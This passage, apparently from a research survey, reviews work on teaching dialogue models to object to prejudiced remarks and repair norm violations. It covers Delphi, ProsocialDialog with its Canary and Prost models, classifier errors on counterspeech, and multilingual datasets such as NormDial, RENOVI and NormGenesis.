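The public also found worse errors. Jiang and colleagues put Delphi online in October 2021, and the demo eventually received more than four million queries. Visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. In its verdicts, spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents was okay, and only $15 billion was wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer.

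Recruiting a wider range of workers would help with the left-hand example, but it wouldn't meet the main objection. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that even a perfectly representative survey would show only what people approve of at a given time, and that their approval doesn't make it right.

They contrast averaging people's moral judgements with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a true weight that anybody could check. Moral questions have no such check, and the average opinion is often the prejudice of the day. Hostility to Roma people is widespread in Europe and in some places a majority view, and in the nineteenth century many respectable people defended slavery. A model that learned the average judgement of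 either population would reproduce its prejudice.

Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reports what people think without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which answers "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, even if its makers call it descriptive. This also makes the workers' disagreements, which would be useful information in a survey, a problem, because a system that has to give one answer can't follow two contradictory norms at once.

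They also object on political grounds. Societies revise their norms through argument, and people can't argue with a statistical average. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy", since it appeals to a majority that never got to debate or vote. It also leaves nobody accountable. The workers made the original judgements but have no control over what a model does with them, the model can't be held responsible, and the researchers can say they only reported other people's views.

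The objection to averages is right, and it applies even when a rule of thumb is softly worded. A model that tells a user it's unfair to assume women are less qualified has taken a side. But dialogue models can't avoid taking sides by having no written norms. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines with built-in safety features, comparable to seat belts, to machines that make moral judgements. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the safety layer that changes the subject. Its classifier also learned from crowdworkers, so it applies a crowd's norms without stating them, whereas a user who is told the rule can at least dispute it.

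### Keeping disagreement, swapping norms and ruling out prejudice

One response to the objection is to keep the disagreement in the data. ETHICS discards contested cases, whereas Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus record conflicting rules side by side. Ziems and colleagues also asked their workers about their politics and moral outlook, so a developer can see whether a rule appeals mainly to liberals. They say they don't mean to settle moral disputes.

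A developer might let the model object only when the workers expect at least 75% of people to accept the rule, and have it stay neutral otherwise. This would work well for marijuana but fail for prejudice against the Roma. In a country where most people look down on the Roma, an accurate estimate would put the rule against doing so below the threshold, and the model would stay neutral about the prejudice that most needs an objection. The estimates are also guesses by workers in the United States about the rest of the world.

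Another response is to let one list of norms be swapped for another. Ziems and colleagues hope that explicit rules will lead to systems that can accommodate different moral viewpoints, and researchers have since drawn up separate norm lists for Chinese and Korean. Swapping lists is the obvious solution for table manners and greetings. For prejudice, much depends on who chooses the list. If users choose, someone who makes racist remarks can pick rules that permit them, and the model will go back to agreeing with those remarks. If the developer chooses one list per country, minorities in each country are still subject to the majority's list.

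Jiang and colleagues respond by adding top-down rules against prejudice. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgements and later argued that principles of justice should correct those patterns. Their 2025 account is also more modest than the original paper. In it, they describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, and they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents.

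To measure prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. It did worst on groups defined by wealth or class, where it rejected about 6%. The team then paid workers to check and correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public demo, most of them about gender, race or other identities. A new version trained with these checked answers added rejected 0.7% of the statements.

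Changing one word in the statements made more difference than the new data. The original Delphi rejected only 0.2% of them when they read "should have the right". With the earlier wording, it seems to have treated many of them as claims about how the world is, and in much of the world poor people do struggle to keep property. Its training data mixes descriptions and prescriptions, much as Talat and colleagues complain. Anyone writing rules for a dialogue model should therefore phrase them as what people ought to do.

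The corrected answers still came from crowdworkers, but a further version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds rules from above. It splits an action into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on several paraphrases, and adds verdicts based on ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then searches for the final verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone gave a neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good", while the hybrid gave a negative one. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme queries from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Some of that fall may not reflect worse verdicts, since the rules are meant to overrule the crowd when it is wrong.

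Adding rules has a drawback that Jiang and colleagues partly acknowledge. They learned from crowds partly to keep their own values out of the system as far as possible, and whoever picks Gert's ten rules or the Universal Declaration puts some of their own values back in. For prejudice this drawback is worth accepting, because it may be a long time before a majority condemns hatred of the Roma. But someone has to take responsibility for the choice of rules. A company that publishes its own rules for an assistant can't blame anonymous workers for them, which deals with part of the complaint about accountability. Its users can see the rules and object to them, though they can't change them.

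## Building and testing a model that objects constructively

In 2022 Kim and colleagues used rules of thumb to collect the written objections that earlier researchers had lacked. Their dataset, ProsocialDialog, contains 58,137 dialogues in which one speaker says something prejudiced, cruel or dangerous and the other objects. They used it to train one model, Canary, to label how serious a remark is and write a rule that applies to it, and another, Prost, to write the reply. People strongly preferred Prost's replies to GPT-3's, but it is much less clear how much the written rules contributed.

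### Writing the dialogues with GPT-3

Writing thousands of bigoted remarks could harm people, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate the offensive speaker's lines and had crowdworkers write the objections.

The opening remarks came from three collections of norms: Social Chemistry 101 (62%), the Social Bias Inference Corpus (21%) and ETHICS (17%). GPT-3 turned short descriptions, such as "not getting treatment for my sick child", into first-person remarks. It then generated a question from the other speaker and an answer in which the first speaker stuck to the bad behaviour. The prompt described the first speaker as "a toxically biased chatbot", and GPT-3 readily produced text that fit this description.

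Next, a worker chose one or two rules from a list of suggestions, or wrote new ones, and wrote a reply based on them. About 60% of the rules were new. A worker who saw nothing wrong with the remark carried on the conversation. GPT-3 then answered, a worker replied again, and the dialogue ended after at most six turns. Workers also had to correct at least one earlier message in each dialogue, because GPT-3's messages sometimes didn't fit the conversation and some objections were too harsh.

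Finally, three workers checked each dialogue for incoherent or rude messages and sent it back for rewriting if any of them complained. Workers sent back 13.9% of the dialogues in the first round of checks and 3.5% in the second. The finished dataset has 331,362 messages and 160,295 different rules.

Some poor replies still made it into the dataset. In one of the five sample dialogues in the paper's appendix, the offensive speaker suggests that Asians should kill themselves. The other speaker asks "who going to make all that delicious Chinese food you love so much?" before adding that it's wrong to hate people for their race. In another, a speaker wants to cut ties with relatives who shut them out after an abortion, and is told that families should try to reconcile. Many people would reject that rule, and the reply criticises the person who was hurt. Five samples are too few to estimate how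 common such replies are, but a model trained on the dataset will learn from them.

The workers had to read the offensive remarks, though not invent them. The team accepted only adults, warned them about the content and let them hand back any task that upset them. It also answered their messages within 24 hours, referred anyone in distress to a free crisis line, and paid about $15 an hour.

### Making an objection easier to accept

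Kim and colleagues wanted replies that an offender might listen to, so they borrowed three techniques from research on receptiveness, or people's willingness to consider opposing views. The first is to ask a question before criticising. The question should restate what the user said, because "Why didn't you tell someone about this?" shows more attention than "Why?" The second is to show empathy, and the third is to suggest something better to do. In the instructions' example, a worker might suggest a nice dinner with a parent to a user who avoids talking to their family. If the offensive speaker gave in, workers were to be warm and encouraging.

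These techniques are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work on chatbot users. Asking users why they made an offensive remark did worst in the Alexa study, though the measure was unfair to that technique. On Twitter, the appeal that helped a little was for empathy with the victims.

ProsocialDialog can't add to this evidence because GPT-3 generated the offensive speaker's lines. When that speaker backs down, the dialogue shows only that backing down was a likely continuation for GPT-3. To test the techniques, researchers would have to give real users either a receptive objection or a blunt one and compare what the users said next.

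The workers didn't always use the techniques either. In one sample, a user wants to pull a fire alarm as a prank. The worker replies, "That sounds like a mean way to waste your time", and advises the user to stop thinking about it, without asking a question, showing empathy or suggesting an alternative.

### Labels from casual to needs intervention

Kim and colleagues asked workers what kind of response the offensive speaker's messages called for, whereas most safety classifiers decide whether a message is acceptable. "Casual" means that ordinary conversation will do. "Needs caution" covers rude, biased or unethical remarks that call for a careful reply. "Needs intervention" covers emergencies, such as medical danger or threats of violence, in which another person has to act. These labels were meant to avoid marking whole subjects as unsafe, since merely mentioning being gay, for example,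 does not call for caution.

Three workers labelled each message and gave a reason for their choice. The team then combined the votes so as to preserve some of the disagreement:

| Votes from the three workers | Final label |
|---|---|
| At least one for intervention | Needs intervention |
| Three for caution | Needs caution |
| Two for caution, one casual | Probably needs caution |
| One for caution, two casual | Possibly needs caution |
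| Three casual | Casual |

Agreement between workers was moderate, at 0.49, and much better than Baheti and colleagues got when they asked workers about stance.

One vote is enough for the "needs intervention" label because missing an emergency could be disastrous, but this rule also causes more false alarms. If each worker wrongly voted for intervention on 2% of harmless messages, independently of the others, nearly 6% of harmless messages would get the label. That rate seems acceptable if the label only leads the model to suggest calling for help, but it would be too high if the label alerted the police.

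A label can change as the conversation goes on. For example, it changes from "needs caution" to "casual" when the user gives up the fire-alarm prank. No dialogue goes from "needs intervention" to "casual", but only because the team told workers that a chatbot can't resolve an emergency by talking.

### Canary and Prost

Canary starts from T5, a general model that turns one piece of text into another. It learns the probability $p(s, r \mid c)$ of a safety label $s$ followed by a rule $r$, given a conversation $c$. For casual conversations, Canary outputs only the label.

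Prost has the same Reddit-trained base as BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained two versions. One writes only a reply $u$. The other writes a rule and then the reply, so that

$$p(r, u \mid c) = p(r \mid c)\, p(u \mid r, c)$$

A rule might help because of the second factor. When the model starts its reply, the rule is already part of the text it is continuing. After a sentence like "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire", an objection is far more likely than a joke about pranks.

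The fire-alarm dialogue shows what each model learns to do:

| Model | What it receives | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | The user's plan to pull the alarm | "Needs caution", then the rule about false alarms |
| Canary, one turn later | The conversation up to the user's change of mind | "Casual" |
| Prost, reply only | The user's plan to pull the alarm | The objection |
| Prost with rules | The user's plan to pull the alarm | The rule, then the objection |

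Prost generates its own rules and works without Canary. Kim and colleagues kept the models separate so that a developer could update Canary when norms change and use its rules to steer another model, without retraining that model.

The best version of Canary, which started from Delphi, chose the right label 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for T5 without extra training on norms. A version that started from Social Chemistry 101 alone scored 73.1%, so the smaller collection didn't help with the labels. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even though labelling an overdose "casual" could lead to a death and confusing "possibly" with "probably" hardly matters.

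### Which replies people preferred

Judges compared Prost's replies head to head with those of other models on 400 test dialogues. One of these models was Instruct GPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of judgements that favoured Prost with rules, then the percentage that favoured the other model. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | More prosocial | More respectful | Better overall |
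|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 63.4 to 9.3 | 23.7 to 11.0 | 75.2 to 10.7 |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 51.9 to 11.9 | 18.8 to 12.2 | 59.1 to 20.2 |
| DialoGPT, trained on the same data | 28.3 to 10.5 | 16.0 to 11.3 | 40.2 to 19.8 |
| Prost without rules | 17.1 to 12.9 | 9.7 to 10.9 | 29.6 to 21.9 |

Prost had a considerable advantage over the two GPT-3 models because it had trained on 42,304 dialogues by the same workers, who followed the same instructions and faced the same offensive speaker as in the test dialogues. The GPT-3 models hadn't seen any of these dialogues. Their prompt introduced the text only as a conversation between two speakers, with no hint that the second speaker should object, and many people would also have replied casually to it.

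The wording of the question also favoured a model trained to object. For prosociality, judges chose the reply that "better implies that the other speaker should behave prosocially", so a reply that lectures the user does well whether or not the user would listen.

DialoGPT had trained on the same mixture of data, so comparing Prost with it removes most of this advantage. Prost still won, but by 40% to 20% instead of 75% to 11%. DialoGPT is a small model and unlikely to beat GPT-3 in general, so the training data probably accounts for much of Prost's lead. This suggests that the dataset is useful, but it is weaker evidence of how the models would compare on offensive remarks from elsewhere.

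Writing a rule first made only a small difference. Judges preferred the version with rules in 29.6% of comparisons and the version without them in 21.9%, and called 48.3% a tie. If each dialogue was judged once, that would be about 118 wins to 88, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The gap in prosociality, the quality that rules should improve most, is smaller and could easily be due to chance. Prost without rules was trained on the same objections, so it may have learned the norms without having to write them out.

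### Giving the rules to a model without the training

Rules helped much more when the model hadn't been trained on the dataset. For 600 test dialogues that Canary didn't label casual, Kim and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-3's prompt, saying that the second speaker "is trying to gently explain" Canary's rule. Judges preferred these replies two to three times as often as GPT-3's ordinary ones, both for prosociality and overall. With Canary's rules, GPT-3 roughly matched Instruct GPT-3 overall and beat it on prosociality.

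To check whether the improvement came from the rule or just from the words "gently explain", the team also gave GPT-3 irrelevant or random rules. Judges preferred the replies with Canary's rules by 55.7% to 28.4%, so the content of the rule matters. This is the paper's best evidence that a developer can change a model's objections by changing a written norm, without retraining.

### Objecting to real Reddit comments

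GPT-3 was the offender in all the test dialogues, so Kim and colleagues also tried the models on offensive Reddit comments written by people, taken from the ToxiChat dataset. They scored the replies with the classifiers that Baheti and colleagues had trained on that dataset. The last column gives the share of replies containing a word or phrase from a list of profanities and slurs.

| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Flagged as offensive | Listed words |
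|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost with rules | 4.6% | 38.7% | 19.3% | 13.3% |
| Prost, reply only | 7.3% | 14.8% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| BlenderBot | 24.2% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3 | 18.6% | 11.2% | 41.0% | 26.6% |
| DialoGPT | 13.8% | 6.6% | 29.6% | 5.6% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 12.7% | 5.3% |

Both versions of Prost rarely agreed with the offensive comment. Even after training on tens of thousands of objections, the version without rules disagreed only slightly more often than BlenderBot, and most of its replies were neutral. Having the model write a rule before replying raised disagreement from 14.8% to 38.7%, a far bigger effect than in the head-to-head evaluation. One plausible reason is that Reddit comments differ from the training dialogues, so the model falls back on small talk unless it has first written a rule that commits it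 to objecting.

The newer models BlenderBot 2 and Instruct GPT-3 did well at avoiding offence, but they did so by staying neutral in 95.3% and 90% of their replies, respectively. Kim and colleagues argue that a user may take a neutral answer to a bigoted remark as approval. Instruct GPT-3 would be the best choice if developers considered only the rate of offensive replies, but it objected to only about one comment in thirty.

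The figures are less precise than they look. The rows for DialoGPT, BlenderBot and GPT-3 match those Baheti and colleagues had published for 500 threads. Most of the new percentages are impossible for a sample of 500, but they fit a sample of 150. If the sample was 150, Prost with rules disagreed about 58 times and the version without rules about 22 times.

The classifiers also make many mistakes. The stance classifier had an F1 of only 0.35 out of 1 on disagreement between neighbouring messages. For the two models that Baheti and colleagues also had people rate, the overall rate of disagreement it found was within a percentage point of the rate people found, which suggests that its errors partly cancelled out. They may not cancel out for Prost, whose replies are unlike those the classifier was trained on.

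### When a classifier takes an objection for an insult

The share of replies flagged as offensive rose from 6.0% to 19.3% when Prost generated rules. Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier misread the objections. A sentence like "It's not right to think gays are animals" shares most of its words with the prejudiced remark, and a classifier that gives too little weight to "not right" will flag it. As evidence, they report that negation words appear in 88% of the replies with rules and 72% of those without. This shows that the model used negation more often, but not that the flagged replies were harmless.

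A rough calculation shows how often the classifier would have to make this mistake. Suppose that the extra objections replaced neutral replies and nothing else changed. Then the share of them that it wrongly flagged would be

$$f = \frac{19.3 - 6.0}{38.7 - 14.8} \approx 0.56$$

So it would have to misread more than half of the new objections.

Other classifiers' error rates on objections vary widely. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested several on replies that human experts had written to hate speech. A classifier based on the ToxiGen dataset wrongly flagged 24.4% of the replies, compared with 20.0% for Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer, and 8.9% for GPT-4. Errors at these rates would explain less than half of the rise.

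*HateCheck* (2020), a set of targeted tests for hate-speech classifiers, included objections that quote the hateful sentence. Three of the four classifiers correctly labelled only 15.6% to 32.9% of these as acceptable. The classifier in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) misclassified every objection that quoted or referred to hate speech. Errors at these rates would easily explain the whole rise.

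Part of the difference is probably due to how much of the prejudice an objection repeats. In the material Gligorić and colleagues used, the longest run of words a reply shared with the remark it answered averaged only 3.4 words. The example from Prost restates a whole prejudice, so it is more like the quotations in *HateCheck*.

Two other findings support the explanation. Baheti and colleagues had already seen the classifier overestimate offence in an unfamiliar model, though on a smaller sample of threads. It labelled 19.6% of BlenderBot's replies offensive, while people judged 13.6% offensive. And judges in the head-to-head evaluation, who should have noticed if writing rules made Prost ruder, found it equally respectful with and without them, calling 79.3% of those comparisons a tie.

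The explanation is therefore probably right for most of the flagged replies. But if the sample was 150 threads, only about 29 replies were flagged, and one person could have read them all in a few minutes. The paper reports no such check. Anyone who trains a model to object should have people read the replies that a classifier flags.

A classifier's misreadings also matter once a model is in use. If a safety layer such as BlenderBot's used a classifier like these, it would let through a bland answer to a bigoted user but replace a reply that objects with a change of subject.

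Commercial tools have the same weakness. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. All five flagged too many objections to hate speech and missed too much hate that avoided slurs. They often relied on the names of groups, even though a good objection to prejudice usually has to name the group it defends. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made OpenAI's service more likely to flag harmless text.

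Researchers have tried two remedies. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* describes a system that finds the quoted words in a message, checks whether they are hateful, and then checks whether the rest of the message supports them. It flags the message only if both are true. This works only when the writer uses quotation marks, and Prost's example has none.

Gligorić and colleagues instead used prompts that teach a language model the difference between using words and mentioning them, which reduced its errors. This distinction seems to be the right thing to teach, because across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the objections in which it had mistaken mention for use, but only 4.5% of the others. A chatbot's developer can also show the classifier the user's message, which a moderation service may never see, alongside the draft reply. This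 should make it easier to tell who holds the prejudice.

### Objecting when nothing is wrong

Kim and colleagues warn that training on ProsocialDialog alone can produce a "negativity-prone chatbot". They therefore mixed in six datasets of ordinary conversation, much as Ung and colleagues mixed small talk with apologies. Canary still sometimes labels a casual conversation as needing caution or writes an irrelevant rule, and Prost gives some incoherent or inappropriate replies. The rules also reflect the people who wrote them. Of the workers who answered an optional survey, 73% were white and 62% leaned liberal.

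Das and Srihari looked for such problems in other models in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning* (2024). They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 2, on ProsocialDialog and then on a dataset of empathetic conversations. The models handled obvious cases fairly well, but they answered some worrying remarks with platitudes, missed subtle problems in everyday conversation, and sometimes reacted inappropriately when the user had said nothing wrong. The test was somewhat harsh, because each model saw only the message just before its reply.

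The remedy was to show the model bad replies as well as good ones. A second model generated antisocial replies, and training pushed the main model to treat them as a worse match for the conversation than the human reply. Das and Srihari tried this on a small version of T5 and used a classifier to label its replies to everyday messages. The share of replies in the four categories above "casual" was 34.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 13.7% with the full method.

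Leaving out the rules of thumb raised this figure only to 15.4%, while leaving out the generated bad replies raised it to 22.5%. The contrast with bad replies therefore had a much larger effect than the rules. As in the comparison between the two versions of Prost, the rules added little to a model already trained on good replies.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Das and Srihari trained the scoring classifier on ProsocialDialog and also used it to rank replies during training and to choose among drafts afterwards, so the model was optimised for the classifier that scored it. The classifier also agreed only moderately with a human annotator, with agreement between 0.48 and 0.67 depending on the model.

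### Later uses of the dataset

ProsocialDialog was soon used to train more general chatbots. *SODA* (2022) describes COSMO, a chatbot trained mostly on a large collection of everyday conversations. Its developers added ProsocialDialog to the training data because chatbots often agree with toxic users.

By 2025 researchers were also using ProsocialDialog to train safety classifiers in several languages. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect unsafe replies. ProsocialDialog supplied 120,000 of the 213,300 training messages, all of which the organisers translated with GPT-4o mini into seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Portuguese. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rate a random unsafe reply as less safe than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

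The best entry scored 0.965 on translated tests of general safety. On a separate test of cultural and legal norms from 50 countries, the highest score was 0.513, from the organisers' own baseline. The teams' classifiers had learned nothing useful about those norms. A translated rule about reconciling with one's family still comes from workers in the United States and Canada. Weaknesses in the labelling may also have contributed to the low scores, since GPT-4o did much of it and a single annotator checked it.

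Newer work relies less on workers to write the replies. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) steers a model as it generates text, instead of retraining it. Its training data pairs each of about 23,500 prompts with two safe replies, many written by language models, and a label marks which reply is better on a particular quality, such as empathy, sensitivity, truthfulness, helpfulness or being non-judgmental. Kim and colleagues had asked judges which reply did more to imply that the user should behave better. Scoring how judgmental a reply is separately can show when a model objects to the right thing but in a way that users would not accept.

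## Generating dialogues of offence and repair in several languages

SaFeRDialogues and ProsocialDialog are both in English, but a developer who wants a model to apologise well in Korean needs examples that fit how, for instance, a Korean employee apologises to a boss. GPT-3 wrote the offensive speaker's lines in ProsocialDialog. From 2023 on, researchers had newer models write both sides of the conversation, first in Chinese and English and later in Korean. These newer collections cover norm violations in general, meaning any turn that breaks what the speakers' culture expects in that situation. Most of the published examples show bad manners rather than prejudice or abuse.

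### Cheap dialogues, unreliable labels

*NormDial* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) is an early collection of 4,231 dialogues in Chinese and English in which a speaker follows or breaks a norm about, for example, apologies, requests or condolences. ChatGPT extended a short expert list of norms, generated settings for them, wrote the dialogues and labelled each turn. People with long experience of each culture checked the output. The labels cover following and breaking a norm, but not repair, which is what a speaker does to put a violation right.

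For comparison, native speakers wrote 20 dialogues in each language, which took the average writer more than an hour. At that pace, writing the whole collection would take at least 210 hours and cost about $3,200 at $15 an hour. That isn't much for a research project, so generating the dialogues probably saves more on recruiting, training and checking writers. Li and colleagues also worry that people tire of such creative work.

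Raters scored the dialogues for naturalness from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's dialogues scored higher than the human ones in English (4.41 to 4.15) but lower in Chinese (3.78 to 4.50). The human samples were tiny, but the pattern is awkward because more examples are least needed in English.

ChatGPT's labels were worse than its dialogues. It caught 98.8% of the violations in English and 85.6% in Chinese, but only about half of the turns it flagged were violations. Many of the others led up to a violation. A developer who used these labels to place apologies would put about half of them after turns that contained no violation, which would train the model to over-apologise.

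Models also distort how people react to an offence. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared bullying conversations written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 with ten that teenagers had acted out. The share of messages from the victim's supporters that apologised or defended someone was 25% in the teenagers' conversations and between 71% and 99% in the models'. The models were much better at reproducing who gave orders and made accusations. The human sample is small and a GPT model did the labelling, but the gap is very large.

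Realism matters more in the simulated users' feedback than in the model's replies. The replies needn't be realistic, because a developer wants the model to apologise more readily than a teenage bully would. But if every simulated victim protests clearly, the model won't learn to recognise offence in a user who makes a sour joke or just goes quiet.

### Rewriting the offending line

In *RENOVI*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remedy violations as well as label them. Their dataset has 9,258 Chinese dialogues, 512 written by people and 8,746 by ChatGPT. They based it on two theories from communication research.

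Expectancy violations theory holds that people expect certain behaviour, notice when somebody departs far enough from it, and judge the departure as good or bad. Their reaction depends on who did it, where, and how important the norm is. According to interaction adaptation theory, people in a conversation tend to match each other's behaviour and feel pressure to respond in kind. Zhan and colleagues use this to explain why someone who has broken a norm should adjust to the other person.

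They turned the theories into four tasks for a model:

| Task | What the model has to do | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Name the kind of norm and decide whether the line breaks it | Expectancy violations |
| Estimate the impact | Call it high if the line could cause bad feeling or damage the relationship, and low otherwise | Expectancy violations |
| Remedy | Rewrite the line, or advise the speaker how to follow the norm | Interaction adaptation |
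| Justify | Explain which norm the line broke and why the remedy works | Interaction adaptation |

In one dialogue, a student in a café agrees to pay for a classmate's meal, then remarks that a gentleman repays his debts and tells the classmate to pay up later. In the remedy, the student apologises for leaving early and says, "It's my treat." The justification is that friends in China often cover small meals for each other, and that anyone who wants the money back asks politely.

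This remedy replaces the rude line as if the student had never said it, so it isn't a repair in the usual sense. It also turns a loan into a gift. A chatbot could use the same method to fix a draft before the user sees it, which would often be better than changing the subject. But the method doesn't teach a model what to do once the user has read the insult.

The human writers were university lecturers and students who knew Chinese culture well. Twenty started the training and, after an exam, 15 went on to write. Each received a place, a relationship, a topic and some norms, and had to write a dialogue of at least eight turns. ChatGPT received similar scenarios. It listed ways to break the norm, such as criticising someone loudly in public, then built a dialogue around them and rewrote the offending lines.

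ChatGPT's dialogues averaged 2.8 violations in about 10 turns, compared with 2.1 in about 15 turns for dialogues written by people. Its labels also drew more disagreement. Inspectors reviewed all the human dialogues and 500 of ChatGPT's, and could not agree on the labels for 19% of the human dialogues and 37% of ChatGPT's. The chief annotator settled these cases, but the other 8,246 ChatGPT dialogues did not get this review.

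To see what the synthetic dialogues were worth, Zhan and colleagues trained classifiers on about 300 human dialogues, on all of ChatGPT's, or on both. They tested them on other human dialogues. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for a Chinese version of BERT, a small language model often used for classification:

| Task | Human only | ChatGPT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the kind of norm | 51.4 | 27.9 | 59.7 |
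| Spot a violation | 59.3 | 58.8 | 69.7 |
| Estimate its impact | 71.8 | 66.6 | 70.9 |

The 300 human dialogues were at least as useful as the 8,746 synthetic ones for every task, and far more useful for naming the norm. Combining the two sets greatly improved results on two tasks. It slightly worsened BERT's estimates of impact but raised the score of RoBERTa, a similar model, from 76.4 to 78.3. ChatGPT's dialogues are therefore better used to supplement human ones than to replace them.

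ChatGPT did better at the remedies. Six judges read ChatGPT's and people's rewrites of 100 offending lines, and decided that 87% of ChatGPT's solved the problem, compared with 96% of people's. ChatGPT's explanations of what had gone wrong were right 90% of the time, compared with 95% for people's, and were about twice as long. Smaller Chinese models fine-tuned on the dataset were less impressive. The best of the four scored 2.33 out of 3 for the effectiveness of its remedies, and some of the other models' remedies were still impolite.

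### From a norm to a repaired conversation

Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, generated dialogues in which the speaker breaks a norm, realises it and makes amends in the same conversation. They call this type "Violation-to-Resolution". GPT-4.1 did most of the writing, in four steps:

1. The team took NormDial's ten categories of norm and added empathy and respect. For each of the 12 categories they produced ten specific norms per language. A language model drafted the Korean norms from South Korean answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and then adapted NormDial's norms to match them in American English and Chinese. Native speakers or cultural experts checked all 360.
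2. For each norm, GPT-4.1 wrote ten scenarios in which somebody follows it, ten in which somebody breaks it, and ten in which somebody breaks it and repairs the damage. It expanded each scenario into a few sentences about the speakers' relationship, feelings and level of formality.
3. For each norm, an expert rewrote one scenario by hand as an exemplar, and GPT-4.1 revised the others to match its style. It repeated this if the result scored too low, which took 1.2 rounds on average.
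4. GPT-4.1 turned each revised scenario into a dialogue. Every turn has a label for whether it follows the norm, a label for what the speaker is doing, such as apologising or making excuses, and a reason.

The size of the dataset follows from these choices. Multiplying categories, norms, scenarios, types of dialogue and languages gives

$$12 \times 10 \times 10 \times 3 \times 3 = 10{,}800$$

The revision step fixed faults that a translator or a single prompt could easily miss. In one early draft, a Korean man apologised to his friends in polite speech, then immediately switched to casual speech. In another, a Chinese employee addressed a director with both the formal and the informal word for "you" in one sentence. Raters scored language quality from 1 to 5, and revision raised the score from 3.59 to 4.91 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese. The true gain may be smaller, because the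 prompts for the automatic rater labelled the two texts "Initial" and "Refined", which indicated which one was supposed to be better.

In a Korean example of repair, an employee called Minsu presents a wrong sales figure and blames the accounting team. When his boss asks whether he means it was another team's fault, Minsu apologises for making excuses, admits the mistake and offers to send a correction. A model also needs to know how to back down after answering criticism defensively. This example could teach it that, but SaFeRDialogues can't, because its dialogues stop at the recovery reply.

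Other features of the examples suit a chatbot less well. In each language's published repair dialogue, the offender promises to do better, which is risky for a chatbot, and the other person accepts the apology. The offender is always the junior person, either an employee or a student. A chatbot's position is more like a waiter's, so a developer might start with the relationships in RENOVI, which include customer and server. The offences are lateness, interruptions and wrong numbers, and an apology that works for those may sound glib after a racist remark.

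### The order of repair moves

Hong and colleagues counted the moves in the repair dialogues, where "compensation" means offering to make up for the harm:

| Move | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 98.7% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Explanation | 91.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Empathy | 90.6% | 62.0% | 89.2% |
| Compensation | 82.8% | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Humour | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Most common order | Explanation, apology, compensation | Apology, explanation, compensation | Empathy, apology, explanation |
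| Share with that order | 33% | 29% | 32% |

More than 85% of the dialogues used several moves. Hong and colleagues see the different orders of these moves as culturally meaningful and say the results confirm that their method captures such differences. This is too strong, because even within the dataset, about two-thirds of the dialogues in each language don't follow the order associated with that language. A developer who trained a model to apologise in "the Korean order" would be contradicting most of the Korean examples.

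The bigger problem is that GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues. Empathy is much rarer in the Chinese ones, and with 1,200 repair dialogues per language this can't be chance, but the difference is in how GPT-4.1 writes under these instructions. The instructions may have produced some of the pattern. One of the Chinese norms is not to offer excuses before accepting responsibility, which would put the apology ahead of the explanation. The norms can't account for everything, because a similar Korean norm is to apologise immediately without excuses, yet the most common Korean order starts with empathy. The handwritten exemplars may also have set the order for the scenarios that GPT-4.1 revised to match them.

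The way researchers ask for another culture's view also changes the answer. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions about personal problems to eight models. They either asked in the target language and translated the answer, or asked in English for the answer of a "native speaker". One question was about a boyfriend who meets all criticism with "I didn't mean to". Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Answering in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Across the 12 languages other than English, the native-speaker persona made models more likely to recommend confrontation. Won and Hu warn that neither set of answers is evidence about real speakers.

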